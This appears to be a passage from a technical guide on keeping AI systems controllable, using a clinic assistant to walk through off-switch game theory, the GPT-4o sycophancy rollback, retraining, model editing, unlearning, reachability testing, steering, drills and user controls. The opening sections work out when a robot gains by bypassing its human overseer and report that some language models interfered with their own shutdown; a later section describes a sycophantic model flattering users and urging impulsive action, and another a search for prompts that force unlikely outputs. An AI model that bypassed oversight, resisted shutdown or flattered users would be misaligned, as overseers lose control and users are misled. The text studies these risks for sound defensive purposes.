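If the human makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, however, deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7. Acting is worth 7, so the robot does better to bypass her. With an error rate e, deferring is worth 9 − 11e, which is better than acting only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. When the robot is less confident, deferring is still better at higher error rates. If the chance of the good outcome falls to 0.7, acting is worth only 1, while deferring to the same person who errs 30% of the time is worth 3.1.

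Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler isn't, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot with a fallible human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But designers can't just add doubt, because a robot that is less certain than the evidence warrants is also less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between uncertainty and usefulness.

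The kind of error the human makes also matters. Suppose she never blocks a good action but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones, the rate at which the testers in Anthropic's study refused dangerous commands. Deferring to her is then worth about 7.3, slightly more than the 7 the robot gets by acting without her. The robot gains by bypassing a human who too often blocks useful actions, but it gains nothing by bypassing one who approves everything, since deferring to her is also worth 7.

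Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough if she lacks information. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has obtained code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which type of code it obtained. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

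| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user must decide knowing only her own version. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-style code without asking, and asks only about new-style code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Bypassing the user therefore benefits her, even though she makes no mistakes. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, asking would be worth 2, and it would have no reason to bypass her. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or allowing the two a limited exchange of messages, sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

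These results are theorems about idealised agents. They show that an agent can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, and that even one with good intentions can have a reason to avoid being switched off. They don't predict what a language model will do, because ordinary training doesn't give the model an explicit estimate of U or make maximising U its only aim. The original game also has only one round, the robot loses nothing by asking, and the human's decision is its only source of information about U. In laboratory experiments, some language models, but not others, have interfered with their own shutdown, and the results depended heavily on the instructions and set-up.

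An owner does not need to settle the question for a particular model. The clinic can put its off switch in the website's code, under an account that none of the assistant's keys can change, so the switch works whatever the model's incentives are.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

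OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights affect how the model behaves. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

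Before launch, the model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery that people enjoyed. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy and had no launch test for it. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

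Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has an entire section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI had no test for whether a model stayed within that bound.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took around 24 hours, to keep the service stable, but that was still less time than it had taken to notice the problem. The first users to get the update may have had it for nearly five days, about three of them without the corrected prompt.

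A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator suggested a different cause, the system prompt. He claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to changes that could have produced the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday to counter the flattery, which could explain at least some of the differences.

OpenAI could roll back because it still had the old version and the means to run it for everyone. The rollback couldn't undo what people had already done on ChatGPT's advice, and it presumably removed any improvements the update had made. Because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, it hadn't proactively announced the update, so outside organisations that relied on ChatGPT had little reason to retest it that weekend. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the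 metrics are good.

### Retraining

The slowest remedy changes the model's weights. The most general method is retraining, in which developers continue training on corrected examples or with different rewards. As in the original training, each step moves the weights θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss L, the gap between the actual outputs and the desired ones:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the direction in which the loss grows fastest and η sets the size of the step. This can change a broad habit such as flattery, which no single fact or sentence in the model accounts for.

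Retraining a model to fix a fault can also change its other behaviour. The faulty GPT-4o update was itself a round of retraining, and every part of it had looked like an improvement. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to rank its instructions better, but the training also made it less pleasant to chat with. Developers can limit such damage by adding examples of what the model already does well to the training data, but this protects only the behaviour they thought to include.

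Retraining a model from scratch without the offending data would certainly remove that data's influence. This is usually too expensive for large language models, so researchers look for cheaper repairs.

### Model editing

Model editing aims to change one fact in a model without changing the rest. Inside each layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers k by a table of weights W, and the result makes certain words more likely. Suppose k represents the husband of the photographer Grete Stern, and the model names the wrong man. Editors look for the layers that seem to hold the fact, then add a small correction Δ so that (W + Δ)k gives the result for the right man, Horacio Coppola. The AlphaEdit method also chooses Δ so that it has almost no effect on the results for inputs that represent other knowledge. Some methods train a second network to predict the correction, while others keep the weights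 unchanged and attach an extra memory.

Early tests of model editing reported success rates of about 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that Llama 2 had answered wrongly, and only 38.5% of the corrections worked in realistic use. Earlier researchers had fed the model the right answer word by word while it was replying and cut off the reply at the length of that answer. One edited model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but then kept repeating the name, and the earlier tests would have counted this reply as a success.

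Results were much worse when the researchers made 1,000 corrections one after another, as an owner might over a year of complaints. For Llama 2 they were:

| Method | Corrections that worked | Score for leaving unrelated answers intact |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tunes a few weights) | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| WISE (extra memory) | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE (extra memory) | 1.5% | 100% |
| MEMIT (edits located weights) | 0.2% | 0% |

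GRACE protected everything else perfectly but hardly corrected anything, while FT-M corrected about half the errors and badly damaged unrelated knowledge.

Newer methods do less damage. According to *Beyond Memorization* (2025), models edited with AlphaEdit kept most of their general abilities after 100 successive medical edits, while LLaMA models edited with MEMIT broke down and produced output such as random punctuation. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that its method kept a Qwen model within one or two percentage points of its original accuracy on three language tasks through 500 edits, while two competing methods reduced the same model's accuracy to nearly zero after 100. These tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about half, and a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. ManiEdit's result is encouraging, but it comes from the method's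 own developers, and sorting sentences into two classes is a limited test of general ability.

Edits can also fade when someone trains the model further. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned edited models on material unrelated to the edits. In one of the worst cases, 93% of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 worked before fine-tuning, about 50% after fine-tuning only a small set of added weights, and 24% after full fine-tuning. Some edits lasted better. GPT-J, for example, lost almost none of the edits made with the MEMIT method, even after full fine-tuning.

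Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, also found that models lose edited facts more readily than facts from their original training. They report that freezing the edited layers during later training considerably reduces this loss. But Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning erased more edits when the edited layers were frozen than when all layers were trained. The two groups may have used different models and methods, but until someone explains the conflict, an owner should retest every edit after fine-tuning, even if the edited layers were frozen.

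Editing is a poor fit for the clinic because it is suited to correcting a wrong fact, whereas giving dose advice is a behaviour that can take many forms.

### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data. Under the strict definition that Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give in *Position*, it succeeds when the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on all the training data except the part to be forgotten. They criticize researchers for also using the word for making a model refuse questions, give vaguer answers or avoid certain phrases.

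The distinction between removing the influence of data and suppressing outputs is useful to anyone buying a repair. A patient who wants her records out of a training set needs unlearning in the strict sense. The clinic's doctors need suppression, because they want the model to stop giving dose advice, whatever data that advice came from. The distinction also affects testing. Many tests count a failure to answer questions about the removed data as forgetting, so a model that refuses every such question gets a perfect score, even though a model that had never seen the data might answer some of them correctly.

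The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign in the training rule so that each update increases the loss on F. This makes the model less likely to produce those texts. Developers usually add a second term that penalises changes in the model's behaviour on data they want to keep. Another method trains the model on random answers in place of the real ones.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared such methods on Yi-6B, a small open model. At the gentlest setting, three of them gave these accuracies:

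| | Texts to forget | Texts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on kept texts | 71.0% | 58.5% |
| Random answers | 77.7% | 64.7% |

Each method reduced the model's performance on the texts it should have kept nearly as much as on those it should have forgotten. Random answers did little damage but removed almost nothing. Xu and colleagues describe the loss on kept texts as 2 to 5%, but their figures for plain gradient ascent show 11.5 to 16 points, depending on the setting. Repeated requests to forget increased the damage, and some models collapsed so badly that further training could not restore them.

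Fine-tuning also brings back the forgotten material. After one round on the forgotten texts, accuracy on them rose to about 77% for two of the methods. This alone is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, since a model that had never seen those texts would also learn something from them. But Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on other texts, even unrelated ones, also restored accuracy, though more slowly. They also report one case of targeted forgetting that seemed to be permanent.

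*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because one of its two sets of fine-tuning data did not contain the answers. The researchers made a model forget ten invented authors and tested whether it could still produce their names. Then they fine-tuned it on two sets of harmless questions in separate runs. The questions in one set named the forgotten authors but asked about other things, such as their birthplaces. Those in the other set asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions.

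Training on the similarly worded questions consistently restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the authors themselves, even though the similarly worded questions never mentioned those authors. At one setting, a few training steps on them were enough to bring names back, while the questions about the authors restored nothing. In another test, on Harry Potter trivia, training on meaningless filler text restored about as much as training on passages about the books. Rewording the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning made the names much less likely to return and reduced the damage to the rest of the model.

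Forgotten material can also return without fine-tuning. Yoon, Jun and No cite earlier work in which it reappeared after someone paraphrased or translated the question, or stored the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. An IT firm might store the weights that way just to run a model on a cheaper computer. The doctors should therefore keep the reply check even if a supplier tells the clinic that its model has unlearned dose advice.

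## Testing whether the controls work

The clinic can test a supplier's claim that its model has unlearned dose advice, and the IT firm's claim that the off switch works. The simplest tests cover only the model and check whether instructions can make it behave as its owner wants, however a conversation begins. The clinic then has to test the whole system, including its switches, keys and people, because even a model that follows every instruction is little help if the handover button is broken.

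### Reachable and controllable sets

Control theorists usually ask which outputs a system can produce before they look for the input that produces the one they want. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies this question to language models. From a given starting text, a model's reachable set contains every output that some permitted prompt can make it produce. The researchers took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. For each one, a program searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, made the model continue with a chosen token.

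The search succeeded over 97% of the time on each of three early open models when the chosen token was the one that came next in the article. In a smaller test on the model's 75 most probable tokens, it succeeded over 85% of the time. When the researchers picked tokens from the whole range of probabilities, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b, the one model they report in detail.

The 46% is the figure that should worry someone who wants to keep a model within bounds. Some of the least likely tokens became the model's first choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer, so an output that almost never appears in ordinary use may still be easy for a stranger to bring about. The other 54% aren't necessarily out of reach either, since the program may have overlooked a prompt that works. (The test covered single tokens, though, and a sentence of dose advice takes many.)

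Bhargava and colleagues also proved a condition under which no prompt can succeed, but only for a single attention layer, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. The layer's output is the sum of a contribution from the fixed text and a contribution from the prompt. If the fixed text pulls the output too far away from the target, the prompt cannot cancel the pull. The target is unreachable if, at any position in the fixed text,

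‖y⊥‖ > kγ,

where y⊥ is the part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the target, k is the number of tokens in the prompt, and γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest permitted size of the prompt's vectors. The limit grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts can cancel more, and a patient's message box accepts far more than ten tokens. A whole model stacks dozens of such layers, and nobody has a comparable proof for one.

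Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit that Apple has published, moved from single tokens to conversations. A conversation begins in a starting state x₀, such as an opening message, and on each turn someone supplies an input from a permitted set U. A program then measures the reply, for example its length or its formality. The reachable set is

R(x₀, U, t) = all values y that some inputs from U can produce on turn t, starting from x₀.

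The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every starting state. One odd opening message could leave it empty, so the researchers use a looser version, the α-controllable set, which contains every value reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting states. Suppose there are four possible openings and the user can request sentences of length one to ten. If the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from at least three of the four openings, and no other length is, those four lengths make up the controllable set for α = 0.25.

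### How many conversations a test takes

Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues draw samples. They sort the measured values into N categories and count a category as reachable only if it turns up with probability p or more. The chance that m independent conversations all miss such a category is at most (1 − p)^m, and the chance that they miss at least one of the N is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep that chance below δ_R, the tester needs

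m ≥ ln(δ_R/N) / ln(1 − p)

conversations from each starting state, and never fewer than N.

The number of starting states, k, comes from a similar argument. A category that fewer than 1 − α of them can reach has a chance below (1 − α)^k of turning up from all k. The researchers tolerate an error of size ε in the estimated set and a chance δ_C of exceeding it, which gives

k ≥ ln(ε × δ_C) / ln(1 − α).

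Two categories, safe and unsafe, are enough for a bound on dose advice, and *GenCtrl* recommends this split where finer categories would take too many samples. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ_C = 0.05, the second formula gives ln 0.005 / ln 0.9 = 50.3, so the clinic needs 51 opening messages. With δ_R = 0.001 and p = 0.05, the first gives ln 0.0005 / ln 0.95 = 148.2, so each opening needs 149 conversations. That makes 7,599 in all. The overall confidence is (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.001)^51, or about 90%. Looking for rarer outcomes multiplies the work:

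| Rarest outcome the test should catch (p) | Conversations per opening | Total for 51 openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 149 | 7,599 |
| 1% | 757 | 38,607 |
| 0.1% | 7,598 | 387,498 |

If a conversation costs one cent, the first row costs $76 and the last $3,875, which even a small firm could pay. Reading the replies costs more. A program has to label each reply safe or unsafe, and the guarantee covers only those labels, even if they are wrong.

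The formula for m is conservative. In a check on one small model, it gave 104 samples for ten categories of formality, when about 40 would have been enough. However, the appendix's worked example on toxicity gives 2,204 samples, while the formula gives 5,073 with the same settings, so anyone who copies the example will take too few.

### Reaching the safe and excluding the unsafe

Testing whether a model can reach wanted outputs does not show whether it avoids unwanted ones. The controllable set contains only what the model can reach from every sampled opening, so a single opening that yields no unsafe reply removes "unsafe" from the estimate. If the assistant gave dose advice in conversations from 50 of the 51 openings but not from the last, the estimated controllable set would still contain only "safe". An owner who wants to exclude dose advice has to check that no opening's reachable set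 contains "unsafe".

Even then, the test can miss failures rarer than p. Suppose one opening leads to dose advice in 1% of conversations. The chance that 149 test conversations with that opening contain no dose advice is 0.99^149, or 22%, so the clinic could pass the test despite the problem.

A bigger gap is that the test can miss rare openings. Suppose one opening message in 1,000 always draws a dose, perhaps because it is in a language the reply check handles badly. A sample of 51 openings has only a 5% chance of including such a message. If the clinic used a different opening in each of its 7,599 conversations, it would almost certainly find several. It couldn't then measure how often any particular opening goes wrong, but it would get a better estimate of how many patients will get a dose.

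All of these figures hold only for inputs drawn at random from a collection the tester chose, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the guarantees do not carry over to another collection. A patient who badly wants an answer rewords her question until something works, much as the program in *What's the Magic Word?* did, so her inputs are not a random sample. To check the bound against patients like her, the clinic needs testers who try to break it, like the people OpenAI paid to attack GPT-5-Mini. Testers can estimate the failure rate in normal traffic from random conversations, but they need a determined search to get some idea of how hard it is to cause a failure on purpose.

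### What the measurements found

Cheng and colleagues tested their method on tasks that sound easy. In one, a program asked a model for a very short story with a given formality between 0 and 1, measured the result, and told the model whether the story was too formal or not formal enough. The model had five turns in all. Without examples in the prompt, none of three open models with three or four billion weights could reach the full range of formality. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't.

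The feedback often failed to bring the model closer to the target. In one conversation, the program requested a story that was 96.31% formal, and Qwen3-4B wrote one that scored 99.72%. When told this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." After further complaints, it used "immediately", then "without delay", then "at once" again, and the score never fell below 99.6%.

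Larger models did better, but by less than one might hope. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights, given no examples, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for text of random formality. Success on one task didn't predict success on another. Gemma3-4B managed the full range of formality but failed to reach both odd and even numbers from enough of its openings.

A model can also reach every value without responding to the request. Two image generators produced pictures across the whole range of colour saturation, so they were controllable by the definition, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A clinic would have the same problem if its assistant sometimes handed over to the receptionist and sometimes didn't, whatever the patient wrote. The clinic therefore has to measure whether the right input produces the right output,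 as well as whether the output can occur.

### Side effects

A request can also change things that the user didn't want changed. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking models to rewrite texts. They scored every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary, and treated the four scores as coordinates. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the point the user asked for and the point the model reached.

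Take two of the coordinates and an invented text with difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.5. The user wants difficulty 0.7 and the same formality, and the model delivers 0.6 and 0.8. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. The researchers split it into two parts:

- Miscalibration is the shortfall or excess in the requested direction, divided by the change the user requested: 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.
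- Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the sideways movement divided by the model's total movement: 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.71.

The model got most of the way to the requested difficulty, but much of the change just made the text stiffer. The figure of 0.71 is typical. Llama-3.3-70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718 over 2,048 requests, the best of the models tested on this measure. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Larger and newer models hit the requested amount more accurately but had nearly as many side effects. The error was 0.535 when the user wanted text that was harder to read but less formal, or the reverse, compared with 0.404 for requests that moved difficulty and formality in the same direction.

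More detailed instructions reduced miscalibration in a smaller Llama model, but the side effects remained severe. Generating four versions and keeping the closest helped more, bringing the 8-billion-parameter model's median error to 0.404, lower than any larger model achieved in one attempt. But each further doubling of the number of versions cut the error by at most 0.031.

Reinforcement learning on two of the attributes reduced the average error from 0.300 to 0.119. Chang and colleagues also report that it taught the model to control the two more independently, because the gap in side effects between same-direction and opposite-direction requests almost vanished. But in their results, the gap closed mainly because side effects on same-direction requests, the easier kind, rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects on opposite-direction requests barely changed (0.330 to 0.317).

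The clinic therefore has to test a new instruction for more than its intended effect. If the manager asks for shorter replies, someone should check that they still include the telephone number.

### Newer models and outside correction

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones do follow some measurable limits well. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, GPT-6 Astra stayed below a 3,000-word cap in all 50 of its briefs, with a typical length of 2,333 words. Without the cap it typically wrote 7,084 words, so the cap evidently led it to write shorter briefs and didn't just cut them off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached the same cap in 27 of 30 briefs. Both are among the most capable models of the year, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference.

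Reading level is harder to control, at least for cheaper commercial models. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) requested passages in one of five bands of American school grades, such as 8 to 10. They scored each passage by averaging four standard readability formulas. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each hit the requested band in 31.6% of 38 attempts, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 21.1%.

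The researchers then put the model inside a loop of ordinary code. The code scores the text and, if the score falls outside the band, has the model replace words or restructure sentences. It accepts an edit only if the score moves closer to the band and the text keeps enough of its original names, numbers and keywords. After at most five rounds, 92.5% to 98.8% of texts were in the band, depending on the model, with 80 runs per model. The comparison with single prompts isn't exact, because the loop started from existing passages and the prompts started from nothing, but a gap of 60 points or more leaves little doubt that the loop helped.

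This result supports treating controllability as a property of the whole system. The same models that missed the band two times in three became reliable once an external check measured their output and decided whether to accept it. But the method works only where code can measure the goal, and Zhou and colleagues point out that their loop optimises the same score they use to evaluate it. They haven't shown that children find the texts easier. Their content check detects missing material but not altered material, so an edit that turned "your appointment is not confirmed" into "your appointment is confirmed" could pass because every name and number would still be there.

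Activation steering, which pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction, needs similar tests. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. Much greater strength almost always shifted the model's preferences, but the text often drifted off topic or became incoherent. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control weakens as the goal becomes more specific, so getting a model to "be cautious" would be poor evidence that it can be made to "never state a dose".

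The success of a steering attempt is hard to predict. Using 1.4 million steered replies, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) trained a program to predict success from the first few steps of a reply, and it scored about 0.7 on unfamiliar concepts, where 1 would be perfect. An owner who steers a model therefore has to measure the results. A sensible method, given in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), is to run the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts and compare language quality, general ability and safety as well as the trait being steered.

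### Drills and deliberate faults

Once the clinic knows how its model responds, it has to test the switches and the people who use them. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on controllability, covers this in a clause whose headings divide the work into verification and validation. In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it serves its purpose in real use. For example, an off switch that stops the assistant in the two seconds the contract requires passes verification, but it fails validation if nobody is at the desk to press it at eleven at night.

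The headings further divide verification into functional and non-functional testing. A functional test would show whether the switch stops the assistant, and a non-functional test would show how long that takes or whether the switch still works with fifty patients online. The validation section includes the heading "retrospective validation", which presumably means reviewing records of actual operation. The clinic could do this by reading the log of every real handover in the last three months.

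Another part of the specification has headings on the target, criteria, process, effects and side effects of moving a system from one state to another. These headings make a good template for a drill, in which staff trigger a control on purpose and record what happens. Some drills need fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure to see how the rest of the system responds. The clinic could not wait for real failures to test its reply check, because the check might receive only ten real breaches a month.

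| Drill | What staff do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stop during a booking | Press the off switch while the assistant is moving a test appointment | Replies stop within five seconds, and the test patient has exactly one appointment |
| Stop over a dead connection | Block the switch's usual connection, then press it | The website shows only telephone numbers anyway |
| Handover | Have a colleague write that she has taken twelve tablets while the receptionist is on the phone | The receptionist's name appears within a minute, or a doctor's phone rings |
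| Planted dose | Insert a draft reply that contains a dose | The reply check holds the draft and the log records it |
| Crashed check | Switch off the reply check while drafts are waiting | No draft reaches a patient |
| Lost log | Disconnect the log | The manager gets an alarm, and the assistant stops sending replies |
| Rollback | Restore last month's model, prompt and reply check | All three match the records, and test bookings work |

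A crashed check is the easiest of these to overlook. To avoid delays, a programmer may have written the software to release a draft if the check doesn't return a result within a few seconds. Nobody would notice this in normal use, but when the check is overloaded or broken, every reply goes out unchecked.

Staff should run these drills on a copy of the system if a mistake could reach a patient. But a copy may lack the fault they are looking for, such as an administrator's key that somebody forgot to revoke, so they have to run some drills on the live system, with invented patients and at a quiet hour. The receptionist should know that drills happen but not when, because if she is waiting for the tone, the drill only measures how fast she can press a button.

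### What a clean record proves

The arithmetic for the doctors' 500 clean conversations also applies to drills. After n drills without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n.

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 52 | 5.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A script can test the off switch 300 times overnight, but testing the handover requires a receptionist, and weekly drills give only 52 tests a year. After a year without a failure, the clinic still couldn't rule out a handover failure rate of one in 18.

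The acceptable failure rate depends on how often someone needs the control. If the manager stops the assistant five times a year, a failure rate of 1% means one failed stop in twenty years, and he can still have the IT firm take the website down. A company that stops a thousand runaway agents a day would have ten failures a day at the same rate.

One failure in 300 drills raises the upper limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Bringing it back to 1% would take roughly 470 drills in total, with no further failures. If the IT firm repairs the fault, the earlier successes no longer apply to the system in use, so the count starts again. If testers could discard the failed drill as a fluke and keep the other 299, no control could ever fail the test.

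The formula also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real emergencies. Pressing the switch 300 times on one quiet night tests it under a single set of conditions. If the switch fails whenever the server is overloaded, all 300 presses will succeed, but it may still fail in the first real emergency on a busy morning. A better plan spreads the drills over different hours, staff and loads, and includes the faults that could accompany a real emergency.

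### When layers fail together

Owners often answer doubts about one control by adding another. Suppose the clinic has three layers of control against dose advice: the system prompt, the reply check and a second model that reads each draft. Each misses 10% of the cases it should stop. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same case 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all fail on the same cases, the second and third layers add nothing, and 10% get through.

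Most real systems probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and it takes only a small shared weakness to lose most of the benefit. Say that a certain share of cases defeats all three layers for the same reason, and that the layers are otherwise independent. Each still misses 10% overall:

| Cases that defeat all three layers for a shared reason | Cases that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
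| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

If the layers share a weakness in one case out of a hundred, together they fail eleven times as often as the simple multiplication implies. The clinic could easily have such a weakness. For example, the prompt and the second model may both fail on a rare language, while the reply check doesn't recognise the foreign name of the medicine. The reply "That sounds like plenty" contains no number for the check to find, and the second model may classify it as small talk. If both models come from one supplier, a single overnight update could weaken two layers at once.

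In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers were less likely to stop a dangerous command that the classifier had missed than one it had caught, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

Layers that work by different methods should miss fewer of the same cases, for the same reason that a car's fallback should not use the same camera as its main controller. A search for numbers, a model from another supplier and a rule that lets the assistant send only prepared sentences have little in common. But the owner still has to measure how often the layers miss the same cases, because this can't be calculated from each layer's miss rate alone.

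Measuring the overlap in misses between any two layers takes fairly little work. Suppose the IT firm plants 1,000 replies with dose advice and the reply check misses 100 of them. If the second model catches about 90 of those 100, it does as well on them as on other cases. If it catches only 20, the layers share a weakness, and reading the other 80 will probably show what it is. To demonstrate directly that no more than 0.1% gets past all the layers, the firm would need about 3,000 planted replies with none getting through. For either test, the software has to record every layer's result for every planted reply. Many systems stop at the first layer that blocks a reply, so their logs don't show what the later layers would have done.

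## What the controls given to users change

Drills and planted errors test the controls that staff hold. Many products also give users controls, such as a thumbs-down button, a slider or a "Not interested" menu item. Interface designers call this controllability. Someone can use such a control for years without knowing how it affects the model's output, and sometimes the designer doesn't know either.

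### Control without understanding

In *You should not control what you do not understand*, a short position paper from a 2019 workshop, Barbosa and Barbosa argue that giving people control over a model they don't understand is dangerous. People usually learn a tool by trying it out, in a tutorial or with actions they can undo. That works if the tool is predictable, but a model's behaviour is often too complex for anyone to predict. Users also don't know what data the developers trained it on or which inputs it handles well, so what they learn from a few attempts may not hold for the next. If the task matters, experimenting can itself do harm. Barbosa and Barbosa therefore want designers to explain the model before handing over control. They expect people who can foresee the outcomes to avoid risky changes.

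They also distinguish control over an outcome from control over the model, and think that controlling the model requires more understanding. If the clinic's receptionist corrects an appointment the assistant proposed, she changes one booking and can see what she changed. If she also had a slider that set how readily the assistant hands messages over to her, moving it would change how the assistant treats every later message, including those she never sees.

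Trial and error can mislead a user who is adjusting the slider. In the earlier invented figures, the assistant mishandled 3.9% of its messages when it never handed any over, and 2.3% with a loose threshold. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, the receptionist would need about 1,800 messages at each setting, and someone would have to check every one. She would notice the interruptions from handovers within a day, so she would probably learn from experimenting to turn the handovers off.

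Barbosa and Barbosa did no experiment. Other researchers have tested parts of their argument, mostly where people control single outcomes.

### Adjusting a forecast

People often refuse to use a forecasting formula once they know it makes mistakes, even if their own are bigger. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use one. Participants estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model that drew on the same facts, and the researchers told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate estimates earned a bonus. Before starting, most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own.

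In a laboratory study of 288 people, only 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. A second study, with 816 people online, varied the limit:

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
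| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People wanted some control, but the amount hardly affected whether they chose to use the model. In both studies, the groups that could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors than the group that couldn't, because more of them used the model, not because they improved its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues say that participants often made the forecasts worse.

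A third study, with 818 people, had two rounds. Researchers assigned the methods in the first round, and participants chose their own in the second after seeing how they had done. In the second round, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for those who relied on their own judgement, 20.3 for those who adjusted the model freely, 18.2 for those who used it unchanged, and 17.9 for those who could change it by up to 10. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Since participants chose their own method, some of the differences may reflect the kind of people who chose each one. But free adjusters also did significantly worse in the first round than people who had to use the model unchanged.

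Combining the second and third studies gives a rough estimate of how letting people make small changes affects average error. If 47% of people use the model as it is and the rest use their own judgement, the average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or about 21.5 percentiles. If allowing small changes raises the model's share to 70%, the average falls to 0.7 × 17.9 + 0.3 × 24.5, or about 19.9. The benefit would disappear if the changes raised the error of the model's users to 20.3, the error of people who could make changes freely. A limit on the changes is therefore worth having, and it does not seem to make people less willing to use the model.

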